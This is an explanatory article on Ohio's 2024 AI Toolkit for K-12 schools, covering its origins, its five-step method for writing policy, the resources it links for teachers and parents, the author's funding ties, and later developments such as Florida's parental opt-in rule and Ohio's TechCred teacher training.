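# Ohio's 2024 AI Toolkit for K-12 Schools

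## What is the AI Toolkit, and why did Ohio produce it?

The AI Toolkit is an 80-page guide to artificial intelligence for schools in the US state of Ohio, from kindergarten through twelfth grade (K-12). InnovateOhio, the state's office for technology and innovation, published it on February 15, 2024, under the full title "Guidance and Resources to Advance AI Readiness in Ohio Schools". The nonprofit AI Education Project (aiEDU) wrote it. Its seven parts cover how to write a school policy on AI and where superintendents, teachers and parents can find help. The aim is AI literacy, which means knowing what AI is, what it can and cannot do, and how to use it responsibly.

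InnovateOhio describes its *AI Toolkit* in the executive summary as "not intended as a mandate to use artificial intelligence in education", so schools could ignore it. Locally elected boards decide most questions of classroom practice in Ohio's school districts, and a state guide can only persuade them unless the legislature acts. The legislature did so a year later with House Bill 96, a budget law that requires districts to have an AI policy. In the same summary, InnovateOhio promises "a trusted and vetted resource", though it adds in a footnote that a reference to outside material implies no endorsement by InnovateOhio, the governor's office or the state.

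### The people and offices behind it

Two Republicans headed the state government at the time, Governor Mike DeWine and Lieutenant Governor Jon Husted. The project came out of InnovateOhio, which Husted also directed. This was a slightly odd source of school guidance. Axios' *Ohio's new "AI Toolkit" for schools* described InnovateOhio as the office that improves digital tools such as the state's online motor-vehicle services. Ohio has a separate agency for schools, the Department of Education and Workforce (the Department), and its director, Stephen Dackin, publicly supported the AI Toolkit.

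Both men still hold public office in early December 2026, but will leave soon. DeWine appointed Husted to the US Senate in January 2025, to the seat JD Vance gave up to become vice president. Husted lost the special election for that seat to Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, on November 3, 2026 (Stevenson, 2026, *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats’ Senate chances*). His term ends on December 15 (Marietta Times, 2026, *Ohio’s US Senator-elect Sherrod Brown could get an early start in Washington*). DeWine remains governor until January 2027, when he will be succeeded by Amy Acton, a Democrat who defeated Vivek Ramaswamy (Boggs, 2026, *Amy Acton defeats Vivek Ramaswamy, becomes Ohio's first female governor*).

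### Forums and interviews

Husted's connection with aiEDU predates ChatGPT. In March, evidently of 2021, aiEDU hosted an invitation-only online forum on AI education and Ohio's workforce, and more than 20 district superintendents attended. Husted said there that employers had told him "we can't hire enough people" while other Ohioans could not find work. He blamed a mismatch of skills and predicted that the states that fixed it would prosper. He made much the same argument for the AI Toolkit three years later, so the case for it did not originate with generative AI, although generative AI made it urgent.

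Generative AI is AI that produces new text, images or other content on request. OpenAI released the best-known example, ChatGPT, on November 30, 2022. It passed a million users in five days, according to *National AI Literacy Day* by OhioX, the state's technology trade association. Students could now get a passable essay just by asking for one. Husted tried ChatGPT soon after its release and later recalled thinking "this is going to change everything", according to Hannah News' *State Leaders Discuss Opportunities, Risks of AI* (2024).

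In the summer of 2023 Husted and InnovateOhio began holding public forums on AI, the first on July 19 at John Carroll University, near Cleveland. Kroen reported in *Artificial intelligence will soon affect everything we do* that Husted thought AI would create new kinds of jobs and help fill gaps in a workforce that Ohio expects to shrink every year. Husted admitted that nobody in the room, including him, had all the answers. He wanted the state and its educators "on the leading edge of this and not a laggard".

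Husted spoke more about schools at the second forum, held on August 1 at the University of Cincinnati. He suggested that AI could act as a personal tutor, helping students with homework and with concepts they had not grasped (University of Cincinnati, *Lt. Gov. Jon Husted leads AI panel at UC's 1819 Innovation Hub*, 2023). He was impatient with worries about cheating, which dominated much early discussion of ChatGPT in schools. *UC hosts artificial intelligence forum featuring experts from Kroger, P&G, Microsoft, TQL* (Dykes, 2023) quotes him as saying, "Let's figure out how to integrate it into education systems." InnovateOhio counts a third forum that year, but OhioX co-hosted only the first two, and the state's announcement of the AI Toolkit gives no place or date for the third.

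The official account gives these forums a good deal of weight. In InnovateOhio's *Husted Announces AI Education Toolkit for K-12 Educators* (2024), the launch press release, Husted said that "the predominant request was educators wanting help implementing the technology in the classroom". He may be right, but few, if any, schoolteachers appear on the programs. The Cincinnati panelists came from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Procter & Gamble and KPMG, a children's hospital and two universities. The Cleveland speakers in The Ohio Channel's *Lt. Governor Jon Husted* (2023) were a similar mix of technologists, professors and a radiologist, plus Alex Kotran, chief executive of aiEDU. If teachers and principals asked for help, they presumably did so from the audience or at the third forum. OhioX's *AI in Ohio schools* attributes the request more loosely to "industry and education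 leaders".

The need for guidance is still clear. In a 2023 survey by the trade publication Education Week, 55 percent of respondents saw a growing need for guidance or policy on AI in the classroom. But the better evidence of what Ohio's schools wanted comes from the next step, when aiEDU asked them.

With support from the Teaching Institute for Excellence in STEM (TIES), aiEDU interviewed superintendents, educators, technology directors and people from civic organizations. It asked what values AI in schools should serve, how schools were already using and governing it, and what they hoped to achieve and how. One interviewee did not mind "flying by the seat of our pants" but thought districts would benefit from "some type of roadmap", including where a good district should be by the end of 2024. InnovateOhio lists the kinds of people interviewed but not how many, so it is difficult to judge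 how well they represented the state.

The interviews produced five premises that explain much of the toolkit's design. Schools already had plenty of high-level principles and wanted guidance they could act on. Much good work existed elsewhere, so aiEDU should draw on it. Schools needed a proper method for turning principles into practice, and that method had to adapt to each district's circumstances. The last premise, and the least expected in a guide to writing policy, is that a formal policy is sometimes the wrong tool and informal guidance or staff training may do more.

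The introduction also describes the people aiEDU had in mind. A history teacher does not want to ban AI, because his students will use it in college, but he fears it will weaken their ability to research and reason on their own. A counselor investigating online bullying finds students making and sharing fake images. The parent of a child with a learning disability wonders whether an AI diagnostic tool will get the diagnosis wrong. These cases are closer to schools' everyday concerns than the jobs and competition Husted had focused on in his speeches that summer.

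### The launch, and Husted's reasons

Husted presented the AI Toolkit on February 15, 2024 at Northmont High School, outside Dayton. The Ohio Channel's *Lt. Governor Jon Husted* (2024) lists six speakers: Husted, Dackin, Kotran, Northmont superintendent Tony Thomas, Lakota district curriculum director Andrew Wheatley, and Erica Kempf, who taught English at Northmont High.

Kempf told the Dayton Daily News that she had been wary of AI, but the previous fall she had her sophomores research it, including its effects on college applications and on students with special needs. They questioned administrators and college professors and brought articles to class. Two of the students came away with a favorable view of tools like ChatGPT. A third, Jerryl Briggs, still felt indifferent, but thought AI could be very positive if someone dealt with its drawbacks, including misinformation.

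Husted talked mainly about the economy. "We want Ohio to be the dominant economic force in the Midwest," he said, and for that "we need talent". He also stressed that schools did not have to use the guide or teach AI. In the launch release he added that AI "is here to stay", and InnovateOhio said the goal was to prepare students for jobs in an AI-driven world. In an interview a few months earlier, OhioX's *Ohio’s AI Opportunity*, he had argued that children will encounter AI outside school whatever the school does, and that employers will want graduates who can use it. He based this on a broader claim about history, that societies "either dominate or become submissive" depending on how they take up new technologies.

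The first part of this argument is fairly strong. If students are going to use these systems anyway, a school that teaches nothing about them leaves what students learn about AI to chance. But this is a reason to teach students about AI, and it gives much less reason to think that using AI in lessons helps anyone learn history or algebra. Husted raised the tutor as a possibility, and the launch release contains no evidence that AI helps or harms learning. Kotran gave a different reason from Husted's. He wanted the knowledge to reach everyone, "especially those likely to be disproportionately impacted by AI systems", and he spoke of citizens and consumers as well as workers.

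DeWine's part is much less clear. He was not among the six speakers, the launch release quotes Husted, Dackin and Kotran but not the governor, and searches found no public statement by him about the AI Toolkit. Even so, Paul Imhoff of the Buckeye Association of School Administrators, which represents superintendents, commended DeWine and Husted together for their leadership, and the association of Ohio's educational service centers (regional agencies that train and support districts) thanked "the DeWine Administration". The AI Toolkit seems to be a product of DeWine's administration rather than his own project. The following year he signed House Bill 96, which did more to bind schools than anything he is on record as doing for the guide.

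### Ohio among the states

Shortly after the launch, aiEDU's *Ohio creates first-in-nation public school AI resource and curriculum guide* presented Ohio as the first state to offer its K-12 districts official guidance on AI instruction. It refers readers to Crain's Cleveland Business.

The headline was wrong. Klein (2024) reported for Education Week, in *Districts Are Hungry for AI Guidance. Here’s How One State Crafted It*, that West Virginia had become the third state with AI guidance for schools, after California and Oregon, five weeks before Ohio's launch. At least 11 more states were preparing guidance. West Virginia had also published resources for teaching about AI alongside its guidance, so the headline was wrong even if it referred only to teaching materials. In April 2024, OhioX, which had every reason to be generous, ranked the AI Toolkit seventh in the country and first in the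 Midwest. That ranking fits Klein's count if three other states published guidance in the five weeks between West Virginia and Ohio.

Ohio deserves some credit for publishing its toolkit early, when most states had published nothing. In West Virginia, officials at the state education agency wrote the guidance themselves and focused on how existing rules about cheating and student privacy applied to AI. Ohio's technology office instead commissioned an outside nonprofit, and the resulting toolkit leaves far more decisions to districts.

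### Reception in 2024

Five days after the launch, Husted's office released a set of endorsements, InnovateOhio's *What They're Saying* (2024). It contains ten statements, all favorable, from eleven organizations, including the associations of school boards, superintendents, principals and school business officials, two technology trade groups and the Thomas B. Fordham Institute, an education policy think tank. The Ohio Innovation and Technology Association gave the strongest praise, calling the toolkit "the most robust set of tools and resources in the nation". Chad Aldis of the Fordham Institute was more informative, saying that AI had left schools "playing catch up" on policy and that the guide had gathered good material from elsewhere into one place.

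The unanimity means little, because the lieutenant governor's office collected and published the statements, and five of the eleven organizations mention helping with the work. The superintendents' association was "proud to contribute", the school boards association and the two principals' associations had given input or feedback, and OhioX described its "partnership in crafting the AI Toolkit". Still, these groups' members would have to use the toolkit, and their early involvement probably made it more usable. The school boards association was among the more measured, calling the guide "a starting point" and noting that technology cannot replace the impact of teachers.

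The release mentions no teachers' union. The Ohio Education Association, which represents teachers in local districts, separately told Axios that the AI Toolkit was a "good jumping off point", but that AI "can never and should never replace" the expertise of professional educators. It also wanted trained staff to use the tools. This need for training is a larger qualification than the union's friendly tone suggests, because a guide can recommend training but cannot fund it.

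The state measured the toolkit's success by web traffic. On June 24, the Ohio Department of Education and Workforce announced in *AI Education Toolkit reaches milestone* (2024) that people had visited the website more than 30,000 times since the launch. That is about 230 visits a day over four months, which is respectable for a government document about school policy. OhioX had reported in April that over 20,000 Ohioans had accessed the guide. If both figures come from the same counter, daily traffic in the second two months was about half that of the first two.

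The total counts visits, though, so one superintendent who returns ten times can add as many as ten people who close the page after a few seconds. OhioX's "Ohioans" may well be visits too, and some of the visitors may have lived in other states that were drafting their own guidance. The count does show that word of the AI Toolkit spread, but not how many districts read as far as the five-step method in Part 1 or wrote a policy with it.

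## How does the toolkit tell school leaders to write an AI policy?

InnovateOhio divides the AI Toolkit into seven parts, of which only the first sets out a method for writing policy:

1. A five-step method for developing policy
2. An introduction to the resources, including the Guideline Pool, a list of 21 published sets of AI guidelines
3. Resources for policymakers, step by step
4. Resources for teachers
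5. Resources for parents
6. A summary of each set of guidelines
7. A table of which sets cover which steps, and how fully

OhioX also counted seven parts in February 2024. Some accounts list five, including the Digital Government Hub website's entry for InnovateOhio's guide. The mistake may come from Part 2, which introduces a survey of resources "divided into five parts", meaning Parts 3 to 7.

### The five steps

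aiEDU started from a common complaint in AI ethics, that organizations are better at announcing principles than at acting on them. Its method therefore begins with what a district already believes and ends with rules that somebody can check.

| Step | Inputs | People | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Take stock | Published guidelines, reports and articles; a review of the district's own resources | Superintendents and their staffs, with input from others as needed | A continually updated summary of AI tools, the rules on them and the team in charge |
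| 2. Identify values | Mission statements, handbooks, plans and budgets | As in step 1 | A summary of core values |
| 3. Derive principles | The results of steps 1 and 2; other guidelines if useful | As in step 1 | Principles for adopting, using and retiring AI tools |
| 4. Derive policies | The survey of tools from step 1; the principles from step 3 | Superintendents and their staffs, principals, educators, IT directors, information governance officers | Policies specific enough to check |
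| 5. Put them into practice | The policies; practical conditions in the schools | Everyone in step 4, plus parents | Working policies that the district monitors and revises |

Step 2 deliberately leaves AI out so that a district first decides what it cares about. This is meant to prevent "policy for policy's sake" and to give people something to appeal to when they disagree later. The principles in step 3 are about AI but still too general to enforce. Step 5 begins with training and continues after the policy takes effect, when the district is supposed to collect feedback and change what does not work.

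The column of people is the weakest part of this scheme. Teachers have a definite place only from step 4, when the principles already exist, and parents only at step 5. Students are not on any of the lists, although aiEDU wants their feedback once a policy is running. The elected school board is also missing, which is odd in a state where boards set local policy. Some of aiEDU's recommended sources do better. The Consortium for School Networking (CoSN), an association for school technology leaders, asks whether a district has a team that includes student and parent representatives, and aiEDU cites that question under step 1.

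### Evidence first, then the rule

Step 4 contains most of what is original and difficult in the method. The district first lists the evidence, generated by AI tools or their users, that could show whether a tool meets a principle. It then writes a policy, which must use some of that evidence as its test. Starting with what it can observe makes the district less likely to write a rule like "use AI fairly", which is too vague for anyone to say whether a teacher has broken it.

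The one worked example in InnovateOhio's guide covers steps 3 and 4. In it, a district is committed to eliminating discrimination wherever possible, and it knows from step 1 that AI tools for diagnosing and placing students are on the market. From these it derives the principle that it should evaluate and control potential bias in AI tools. It then looks for evidence and settles on the data used to train a tool. Its resulting policy is to adopt an AI diagnostic tool only if someone can demonstrate that the tool's training data are "representative of the student population" it will assess.

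This rule is specific enough that a product can fail it, but it is harder to apply than it looks. Few districts could inspect a company's training data, so they would have to rely on the company's description, and a company that builds on another firm's general-purpose model may not know what the data contained. A strict reading of the rule might exclude almost every product on sale.

Representative data do not guarantee fair results either. If schools have long overlooked dyslexia in children who are still learning English, a tool trained on a perfectly representative sample of past diagnoses would overlook it too. Knowing how often the tool is wrong about each group of students would be more useful, but someone would have to test it on real students to find out.

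Such tests are scarce. In Part 3, aiEDU writes that there is no ongoing program to evaluate how well AI systems work in real-world settings, in education or elsewhere, and calls this an "evidence gap". The gap weakens the method more than aiEDU acknowledges. If the list of evidence in the first half of step 4 is nearly empty, a district has little to use in the second half. It can run a small trial of its own, fall back on indirect evidence such as training data or a vendor's privacy terms, or decline to buy.

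aiEDU saw some reason for optimism in a 2022 roadmap in which the United States and the European Union promised joint work on testing AI. It also noted that President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, to create benchmarks for evaluating AI. Donald Trump revoked that order on returning to office in January 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* reported.

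Federal testing continued in July 2026, when NIST unveiled the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that will grade models in select areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). But a model's grade is weak evidence of whether a tutoring product built on it helps eighth graders with fractions.

The gap in evaluating AI tools for schools seems about as wide as it was. *What States Get Wrong In Their AI Education Guidance* (Boser and Hensley, 2026) cites a December 2025 report by the nonprofit Digital Promise that found national evaluation of AI tools lacking. Georgia's guidance links to a catalog of vetted apps, but the vetting covers security and privacy, not whether students learn more.

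### The history teacher, step by step

The method works better where a school can gather the evidence itself. The worried history teacher from aiEDU's introduction is a good example. aiEDU does not return to him, so the following illustration of how the steps might apply to his case does not come from the AI Toolkit.

In step 1, the superintendent's staff find out which chatbots students use on their phones and school laptops. They read the district's academic integrity policy, which forbids handing in another person's work but does not mention software. They also learn that one teacher has tried AI in class and that the district has no money for training this year.

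For step 2, they turn to the mission statement, which promises graduates who think for themselves and are ready for college. These aims conflict here because the teacher expects his students to use AI in college. For such conflicts, the European Commission's 2019 guidelines, which are in the Guideline Pool, recommend "reasoned, evidence-based reflection" over intuition. After some reflection, the district might adopt the principle for step 3 that students may use AI to find and question sources but must be able to make the argument without it.

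Step 4 starts with the possible evidence, including results from software that claims to detect AI writing. Ballotpedia's *AI guidance issued by state departments of education* reports that Hawaii and Washington caution educators against such software and that Mississippi warns it can be inaccurate. North Carolina's guidance recommends that students share their AI chats with the teacher, but Boser and Hensley object that this would give teachers much more to read. They prefer Delaware's suggestion of looking at how a piece of work developed, which would make notes and drafts count as evidence, and they also favor more writing in class. When a teacher allows AI for a research essay, the district could require students to keep their notes and drafts and then defend the essay's argument in class, in writing and without AI.

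In step 5, the history teachers agree on how to grade the in-class defense, and the school explains the rule to parents before the semester starts. At the end of the year, the teachers compare in-class writing from the fall and the spring. If students are arguing less well, the district should reconsider, although it would be hard to tell whether AI was the cause from a few dozen essays and no comparison group. The district may also decide that a page of guidance from the history department is enough and that the board doesn't need to adopt anything. aiEDU would accept that decision.

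### The Guideline Pool

A district can draw on the toolkit's Guideline Pool when writing its principles and rules. The pool includes twelve sets of guidelines about AI in schools, all from 2023, and nine about AI in general, from 2016 to 2023.

The education sets are much more useful to a school board. Oregon's education department covers generative AI in 11 pages, with tables of classroom strategies and a short guide to the relevant privacy laws. California's has an eight-step safety check for AI systems, which includes how long they retain data. CoSN's checklist covers topics from procurement to legal liability but, as InnovateOhio's guide points out, doesn't indicate what a good answer would be.

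Michigan Virtual, an online-education nonprofit, has the resources closest to the roadmap that one of aiEDU's interviewees asked for. Its framework describes three stages of district readiness in each of eight areas, such as professional learning and student use, and its planning guide has wording to add to an acceptable use policy. TeachAI, a coalition that publishes AI guidance for schools, has templates for student agreements and letters to parents. Policy Analysis for California Education, a Stanford research center, argues that districts should start training staff before they settle on a policy. Beyond plagiarism, UNESCO considers the risk that generative AI will make people's views artificially alike. Google's guide is a clear introduction, though aiEDU warns that much of it is about Google's own products. ISTE, an educational technology association, and Yale's teaching center also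 have short introductions.

The general sets of principles are less relevant to a board's work. The Asilomar Principles, 23 statements from 2017, include advice not to assume any upper limit on what AI will be able to do, which has held up well. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that AI should be safe, "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". Neither settles whether schools should let sixth graders use a chatbot. The UK's National AI Strategy is a plan for the British economy and seems of little use to a superintendent in Ohio.

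A few of the general sets include practical guidance. The European Commission's guidelines include a checklist for assessing an AI system. IEEE, the engineers' association, recommends that governments write effectiveness and accountability into their contracts with suppliers. A district could do the same when it buys software. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is the best match for step 4, because it treats measurement as central to managing risk.

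aiEDU says most of the pool gives too little help with step 4. The education-focused source it recommends most strongly for that step is the Policy Guidance Framework from EdSAFE, an organization that works on AI safety in education. aiEDU praises the framework's "well-thought-out approach" and finds in it a sound method that other guidelines lack, but thinks it may be too long and complex for its audience. Part 6 lists the framework as "forthcoming" and gives only the address of EdSAFE's website. aiEDU had evidently seen a draft, since it refers to a passage on page 4, but a superintendent who followed the recommendation in February 2024 could not read the framework.

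Part of the pool is also out of date. Of its three sets from the US federal government, only the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights has clearly been dropped. The White House website, which the AI Toolkit linked to, stopped carrying it in January 2025, according to *On day one, Trump rescinds Biden executive order on AI*. The Conference Board judged it "likely no longer operative" in *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order*. The Blueprint was never binding, so a school board can still borrow its five principles, such as protection from unsafe or ineffective systems. But aiEDU had argued that the White House's backing in itself gave those principles weight, and they no longer have that backing.

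NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still offers the 2023 version for download and says a revision is under way. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion", as NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) page notes. Once the revision appears, Ohio districts that rely on the framework for rules about bias should probably compare it with the 2023 version. The US Department of Education's 2023 report, the third federal set, seems to be still in use, since Arizona Department of Education's *Artificial Intelligence* page recommends it and there is no sign that the federal department has withdrawn it.

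### Local choice and its costs

Boser and Hensley of The Learning Agency, an education organization, reviewed AI guidance from 34 states and Puerto Rico and found it "heavy on frameworks and glossaries and light on clear, actionable policies and resources". They do not name Ohio, but the description fits the AI Toolkit fairly well. The toolkit links to five glossaries, and the rule on diagnostic tools is the only policy that aiEDU drafts in full. In its launch release, aiEDU promised "template guidelines for policymakers and superintendents", but the policy templates are links to other organizations' work. aiEDU had made much the same criticism of the Guideline Pool, saying that most of it goes no further than principles.

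Boser and Hensley want states to take a firm position on cheating, for example, and admire Utah's guidance, which tells students not to "submit AI-generated work as their original work". A school board could adopt that rule as written. The AI Toolkit has no equivalent, so a district that wanted one would have to work one out from the toolkit or search its links.

aiEDU's defense is that Ohio's schools differ too much for a "cookie-cutter approach", and that technology and regulation keep changing. This is a reasonable argument for leaving values and rules to districts. A rural district with one IT employee and a suburb with a dozen may well need different policies, and a local board has to answer to parents for whatever it adopts. It is a much weaker argument for leaving the research to districts as well. Whether a reading program works for nine-year-olds should not depend very much on which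 side of a district boundary they live, and it makes little sense for hundreds of districts to investigate the same product separately.

Boser and Hensley's main proposal is for states to test AI tools for safety, privacy and effectiveness and publish recommendations, but leave the choice to districts. Louisiana already does something similar with instructional materials, sorting them into three tiers and letting districts decide what to buy. But a state would lack the same evidence that districts lack. It would have to pay for trials, and companies change their products so often that a rating could be out of date within months. Still, a state agency is far better placed to do this than a superintendent who is also supposed to keep a "continually updated" survey of AI tools and regulations.

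Flexibility helps districts most when they have enough staff to use it. Other districts need a policy text they can adopt now and change later, which Michigan Virtual was already offering in 2023. The Ohio Department of Education and Workforce released one for Ohio at the end of 2025, the *AI Model Policy for Ohio Districts and Schools*, and says the AI Toolkit served as a foundation for it.

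## What does the toolkit offer teachers and parents?

Part 4 of the AI Toolkit is for teachers and Part 5 is for parents. Both are lists of links, with a sentence or two about each, grouped under background, AI in the classroom, and practical templates and tools. Neither part contains its own lessons or rules, and aiEDU intended the teachers' list "simply as a launching point".

### Twenty-six links for teachers

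A teacher who is new to the subject can start with aiEDU's AI in 5 Minutes, which explains what AI is, how it works and what safe use involves. aiEDU's Intro to AI teaches the fundamentals through ten weeks of projects. For shorter lessons, aiEDU has classroom warm-ups, three activities for discussing benefits and risks, hands-on challenges about what AI can and cannot do, and projects for high school students. Teachers can also take its professional-development sessions or subscribe to its monthly newsletter.

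The main guidance on teaching comes from Yale's Poorvu Center for Teaching and Learning. It explains generative AI, describes how to use the technology openly in class, and suggests syllabus wording. The center works with university instructors, so a sixth-grade teacher in Ohio would have to adapt much of the guidance.

Two of the templates are closer to school life. One is Michigan Virtual's wording for an acceptable use policy, which sets out how people may use a school's technology. Most teachers cannot change that policy, but they can show the wording to someone who can. The other is TeachAI's sample agreement in which a student promises to use AI responsibly. The computer science nonprofit Code.org staffs and operates TeachAI, according to TeachAI's *Steering Committee* page.

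The list is a decent starting point for teachers but less useful to those short on time, because aiEDU does not sort the links by subject and gives a grade level for only one, the high school projects. A third-grade teacher would have to open the rest to find out which suit eight-year-olds.

### The same list, shortened for parents

Parents get 18 links, and all 18 are also in the teachers' list. aiEDU removed eight items and added none.

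| Heading | In both lists | Only in the teachers' list |
|---|---|---|
| Background | aiEDU's AI 101, AI in 5 Minutes, Intro to AI and AI Topics; ISTE's introduction, examples of generative AI tools and answers to common questions; five glossaries | None |
| AI in the classroom | aiEDU's AI Snapshots, AI Activities, AI Challenges and Project Dashboard | ISTE's strategies for using AI in class; Yale's guidance for teachers; aiEDU's professional-development sessions and newsletter |
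| Templates and tools | aiEDU's letter to administrators; TeachAI's student agreement | Michigan Virtual's acceptable-use language; Yale's syllabus wording; CoSN's readiness checklist; the European Commission's checklist for trustworthy AI |

aiEDU acknowledges that it wrote or chose some of this material with teachers and school leaders in mind. Its reason for giving it to parents is that it offers "a very valuable grounding" to those who want to be informed partners in their children's education. For the basics this is fair enough, since a parent and a teacher need much the same explanation of what a chatbot is. Home-schooling parents, whom aiEDU also hoped to reach, could use the classroom activities as well. But more than a quarter of the parents' list consists of glossaries, and it is hard to imagine many parents wanting five.

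The selection also fits poorly with aiEDU's argument for including parents. aiEDU begins Part 5 by noting that students use AI outside the classroom for social and recreational purposes, yet none of the 18 descriptions mentions use at home. In Part 6, aiEDU notes that Yale's guidance could help parents, but it isn't in the list for parents. The entry for the ten-week course appears to link to the five-minute introduction instead.

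The two templates for parents are similarly narrow. One is a letter asking school administrators to support the responsible use of AI in lessons, and the other is the student agreement. There is no letter for a parent who wants less AI in lessons, or who wants to know which products the school uses. The toolkit also offers little to the mother in aiEDU's introduction who fears that an AI tool will misdiagnose her child. The item most relevant to her is probably the European Commission's checklist, which is one of the eight items that parents did not get.

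### Permission in Florida

On September 16, 2026, Florida's Board of Education voted to require school districts and charter schools to add AI requirements to their internet safety policies, according to WLRN's *Florida approves statewide AI rules for K-12 schools and colleges* (2026). Saunders (2026) reported in *Florida adopts classroom AI rules requiring parental permission* that parents will have to opt in before students interact directly with AI instructional tools.

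The Florida Department of Education's *Internet Safety Policy*, as put to the board, gives districts until July 1, 2027 to comply. When a district approves a tool, it must tell parents in plain language the tool's name, which grades and subjects will use it, how students will interact with it and how to object. A child whose parents do not opt in must have an alternative without AI of comparable quality. Districts must also publish a list of approved tools, and the tools must keep records of students' interactions for at least 30 days so that parents can see them.

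Part 5 teaches Ohio parents something about AI in general. Knowing which AI product a child's class is about to use is much more practical, even for parents who always say yes. Parents in Florida should be told this, and they can keep their child from using the product.

The Florida rule has drawbacks, though. Teachers may have to prepare the same lesson twice. A parent who never sees the form has in effect refused, so some children will miss out only because an email got lost. The rule also covers only tools that schools provide, not a chatbot on a student's own phone, and it exempts systems that analyze or classify existing data. The diagnostic tool that worried aiEDU's fictional mother might therefore need no permission in Florida either.

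InnovateOhio could have recommended that districts ask parents first, or included a model notice in Part 5, though a guide that schools were free to ignore could not have created a right to refuse.

### aiEDU as author and supplier

aiEDU chose the links and also supplies many of them. Eleven of the 26 items for teachers are its own, as are nine of the 18 for parents. The next largest supplier, ISTE, has four in the teachers' list. aiEDU's share is largest where a teacher is most likely to need something for Monday morning, because all four sets of classroom activities and both resources for continuing professional development are its own. An undated list of partners from MSOE, an engineering university in Milwaukee, shows that aiEDU was working with other organizations in the field, including AI4K12 and the Computer Science Teachers Association. Neither has an item in Part 4.

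aiEDU's funding adds to the concern, since some of its funders gain if schools take up AI. Less than three months before the launch, aiEDU (2023) announced $1 million from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and $250,000 from the NewSchools Venture Fund, which are both philanthropies. But Google's charitable arm, Google.org, had also begun supporting it in 2023, according to aiEDU, and nothing in the AI Toolkit discloses this. MSOE's list of funders includes OpenAI, Microsoft and NVIDIA as well. Those three are absent from the 2025 funders in aiEDU's *The AI Readiness Report* (2025), which still include Google.org and the Salesforce Foundation, alongside the Ballmer Group and the W.K. Kellogg Foundation.

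The ties have grown since. aiEDU's *Traction Update* (2026), a brief for funders with data to March 2026, puts Google's renewed support at $5.7 million. It also describes an advisory contract with the Ohio Department of Education and Workforce that was close to completion, and an offer from Google to provide Gemini AI licenses across Ohio, with aiEDU as the training partner. aiEDU's *Mid-Year Impact Report* (2026) later announced a "renewed partnership" with the Department. These arrangements came after aiEDU picked the links in 2023 and early 2024, but they show what an organization can gain from writing a state's guide.

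Some of these criticisms have good answers. aiEDU labels its own items "From aiEDU", so readers need not mistake them for neutral recommendations. None of the 26 items comes from a technology company, and aiEDU was frank about the limits of Google's guide, which is not what one would expect from an organization captured by the industry. It is also unsurprising that a nonprofit that makes AI lessons lists AI lessons.

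The official disclaimer of endorsement is a weaker reply because it protects the state but does not help teachers judge whether aiEDU's activities are better than someone else's. The links show little sign of bias toward aiEDU's funders. The toolkit more clearly favors aiEDU's own material, and adding a sentence of disclosure and a few competing lesson plans would have solved most of the problem.

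### Cheating

The AI Toolkit has very little on cheating. Its 80 pages contain no guidance on how to discourage or detect it, although Axios reported at the launch that the state's resources included such guidance. "Academic integrity" appears in a principle quoted from TeachAI, and "plagiarism" in a summary of UNESCO's guidance. aiEDU also repeats a survey finding that half of teachers knew of a student who had faced consequences for improper use of AI. Beyond that, teachers have the links to the student agreement, the syllabus wording and the acceptable-use language.

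Axios was probably describing material the document links to. Its article also mentions a project in which students mix songs with AI and a class podcast in which they interview ChatGPT, and neither is in the document itself. The guidance on cheating may well have existed, but teachers would have had to follow the links to find it.

Ohio was not unusual in this. In September 2026 the education news outlet Chalkbeat reviewed AI guidance published by at least 37 states and the District of Columbia. It found that the documents tend to give little space to cheating, often a page or a few paragraphs on academic integrity, and more to AI literacy and ways for teachers to save time. More than a third of the states urge schools not to rely solely on AI detectors, which miss some AI writing and wrongly flag some students' own work. Many of those states offer little else besides acceptable use policies.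 Paige Wyatt, a former English teacher, told Chalkbeat that administrators gave her plenty of advice on using AI for lesson plans but no help with catching students who cheated. She bought detection tools with her own money.

Justin Reich, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who hosts a podcast about AI in schools, told Chalkbeat that the guidance is thin because "there's no evidence-based policy" and "we're just making stuff up". On this view, Ohio could not have told teachers in 2024 how to stop AI cheating, because nobody knows how even two and a half years later.

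This excuses many of the toolkit's gaps, but not all of them. Schools need research to learn whether oral exams or handwritten essays reduce cheating. But they don't need a study to decide whether a student may use AI to outline an essay, because that depends on what the essay is for. aiEDU could have set out the main options for that decision, with an example of each.

Even with a clear definition, enforcement would still be a problem. In Manassas, Virginia, the school board member Sara Brescia proposed a rule against passing off AI work as one's own, with punishments up to expulsion. Her colleagues voted it down in July 2026. One of them, Lisa Stevens, worried that it would burden teachers without giving them any way to identify AI work.

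Florida's rule goes somewhat further than the AI Toolkit. District policies there must cover plagiarism, permitted uses and how to verify that students wrote their own work. Where appropriate, students must be able to show what they know through drafts, reflections on their use of AI, or work done without it. Districts still have to find out for themselves which of these methods work.

### Training for teachers

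Ohio's TechCred program could also pay for the training the Ohio Education Association wanted. It reimburses employers, including school districts, when their workers earn technology credentials. aiEDU worked with the lieutenant governor's office on ways to use it for teachers, and the Department suggested it to districts in *Ohio's AI in Education Strategy released* (2024). According to the Department's flyer for schools, *Upskill your educators through TechCred!*, the program reimburses up to $2,000 per credential for industry-recognized courses that take less than a year.

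Lt. Gov. Husted Comms, the newsletter of Husted's office, reported that one funding round included 1,300 AI credentials for all kinds of employers, and that 62 schools received money to train teachers. These are counts of awards, so they do not show how many teachers finished a course or what they did afterward.

The best-described case is Copley-Fairlawn, a district near Akron, where 15 teachers and administrators took an AI course with the nonprofit aiEDU through TechCred in the fall of 2025. They learned to apply school and state AI policies, use AI tools for students within existing lessons, and evaluate tools for grading and planning. They also practiced designing assignments in which students work with AI. aiEDU's *Building AI Readiness in the Buckeye State* calls the training a "scalable blueprint" for other districts.

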